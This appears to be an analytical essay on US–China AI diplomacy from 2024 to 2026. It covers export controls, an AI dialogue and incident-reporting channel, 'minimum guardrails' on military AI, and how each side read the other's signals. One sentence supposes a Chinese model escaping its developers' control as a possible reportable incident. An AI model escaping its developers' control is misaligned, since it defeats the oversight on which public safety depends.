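The Trump administration's move to block China's indirect access to American AI had obvious domestic causes. Congress was angry about Megaspeed, which American investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, the friendlier relationship did delay export controls, but Chinese observers learned of this only as the restraint was ending.

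In Beijing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi met Trump at the airport that week, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

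### The September summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, two months after Kimi K3 renewed American talk of losing the race. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Some journalists compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. Both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange "views on risks and benefits". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026". The Chinese text also kept the term AI. This agreement matters somewhat because each government had to defend the same commitment at home.

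The commitment was small, however. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what they would have to tell each other. An incident might include any Chinese model that escaped its developers' control, or only one that attacked an American power grid. The passages on AI set no limit on training, require no safety tests and do not mention chips. The agreement also left out the slowdown that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for that month.

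Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted to keep the US–China dialogue small, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In October, after Washington had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry urged the United States to lift such restrictions and "make good use" of the new mechanism (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Much as in Geneva two years before, the Americans wanted to discuss accidents, while the Chinese wanted to discuss restrictions.

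### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

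Bessent described a firmer result the next day, but he put it in two ways in the interview that AsiaOne reported. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover a single drone choosing a target. He also said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to order an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

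The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither version. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not present this as an agreement. Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described. However, a Chinese officer who wanted to know what Xi had promised in Shenzhen would have had to rely on an American television interview, whereas both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024.

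Friendly meetings between the two countries have usually had an unfriendly measure close by.

| Meeting | Friendly result | Unfriendly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear statement | New American chip controls 16 days later |
| South Korea, October 2025 | Truce over export controls | China's order against foreign AI chips days later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Boards for trade and investment | A White House memo accusing Chinese groups of stealing AI, shortly before |
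| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | American agencies told to stop using Chinese AI, within a month |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Remote access rule three days before |

The friendly side may still have been sincere, since large governments do many things at once and diplomats don't usually write export controls. The remote access rule was an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026), and Treasury Secretary Bessent had also negotiated the incident channel. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans meant both to prevent accidents and to hold back Chinese AI.

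### Chinese readings of the slowdown debate

In the American debate in September, the heads of leading American laboratories were asking to go slower, which gave China a different kind of evidence. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that America could not pause without losing its edge to China.

Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, asked Chinese experts about this in an article reprinted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The experts thought both camps were trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, thought politicians wanted to protect American dominance and companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. Ma said no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for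 companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

Amodei had made this reading easy. In the letter calling for a slowdown, he also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese laboratories that copy American models. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe might propose that combination, because a slowdown would be dangerous if the rival used it to take the lead, but so might someone who only wanted to hold China back. Amodei would have sent a clearer signal if he had offered to relax the controls in exchange for a Chinese slowdown that outsiders could verify.

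The experts went too far when they gave the two camps the same motive. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both show that America wants to contain China, it is hard to see what an American could say to count against the theory. Their explanation of the companies' motives is also doubtful, since a company that wants to recover a huge investment would normally prefer to sell more AI sooner. Global Times, which works under censorship, chose these experts and presented none of them as an AI researcher. Its article shows what readers in China heard, but is weaker evidence of what Xi's advisers believed.

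### Cost, visibility and reversibility

A signal is more informative when the sender gives up more to send it, and also when the rival can easily observe it and the sender cannot easily reverse it. Each of the reassuring events was hard to observe, easy to reverse, or both.

| Event | Cost to the sender | What the rival could see | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 chip controls | Lost sales, annoyed allies | The published rule and its effects | Publicly, with embarrassment |
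| Geneva talks | Almost none | Little, even for those in the room | By not meeting again |
| Nuclear statement | Small | The promise, but not compliance | In secret |
| H200 sales | A smaller lead, though with revenue | The rule and any chips delivered | Future sales easily, delivered chips not at all |
| Remote access rule | Lost sales, Chinese anger | The published rule | Publicly |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Small | The announcement | By not answering |

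The H200 sales are the strongest evidence of restraint. Washington can't take back a chip once it is running in a Chinese data centre, so delivering several hundred thousand would have been a major and lasting concession. China seems to have declined most of them.

Some of the difference exists because progress is easier to prove than restraint, however governments behave. DeepSeek let everyone use its model, which proved that the model was strong. A laboratory cannot prove in the same way that it has not built a strong model, because outsiders cannot distinguish an unreleased model from one that does not exist. Evidence of progress therefore tends to arrive in a day, while evidence of restraint accumulates slowly and requires inspectors.

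### Did people discount reassurance?

Concluding that Americans and Chinese responded less to good news than to bad would require a reassuring event that was about as informative as an alarming one but changed their beliefs less.

The H20 comes closest to such a test. Washington made a decision about the chip that went against China in April 2025, then one in China's favour in July. Chinese companies didn't go back to buying, which looks like bias if the two decisions were equally informative and should have cancelled out. But together the decisions also showed, more clearly than either did alone, that Washington could stop the supply whenever it liked. Even an unbiased Chinese official would have been more worried about relying on Nvidia after those months than before. Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and would have discouraged purchases even if it had trusted Washington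 completely.

China's response to the remote access rule is evidence against a general bias toward alarm. The rule was public, damaging and aimed at a quarter of China's AI compute, and Chinese ministries denounced it within a day. Xi still went ahead with the meeting and talked about cooperation on AI safety. He had strong reasons to do so as the host of an Asia-Pacific summit, so his conduct is not a good measure of his beliefs. But a government that overreacted to every alarming signal would probably have done more than issue statements.

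The commentators are the best evidence of bias, because the Global Times experts interpreted opposite American positions in the same way. The reassurance was weak, which is enough to explain why it had so little effect on officials. Between 2024 and 2026, neither government accepted a limit on its own AI development that the other could check, so even a careful observer had little reason to change their expectations.

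The incident channel could still produce a better signal if a government used it to report a dangerous failure in one of its own companies' models. A government intent on winning a race would hesitate to reveal such a weakness to its rival.
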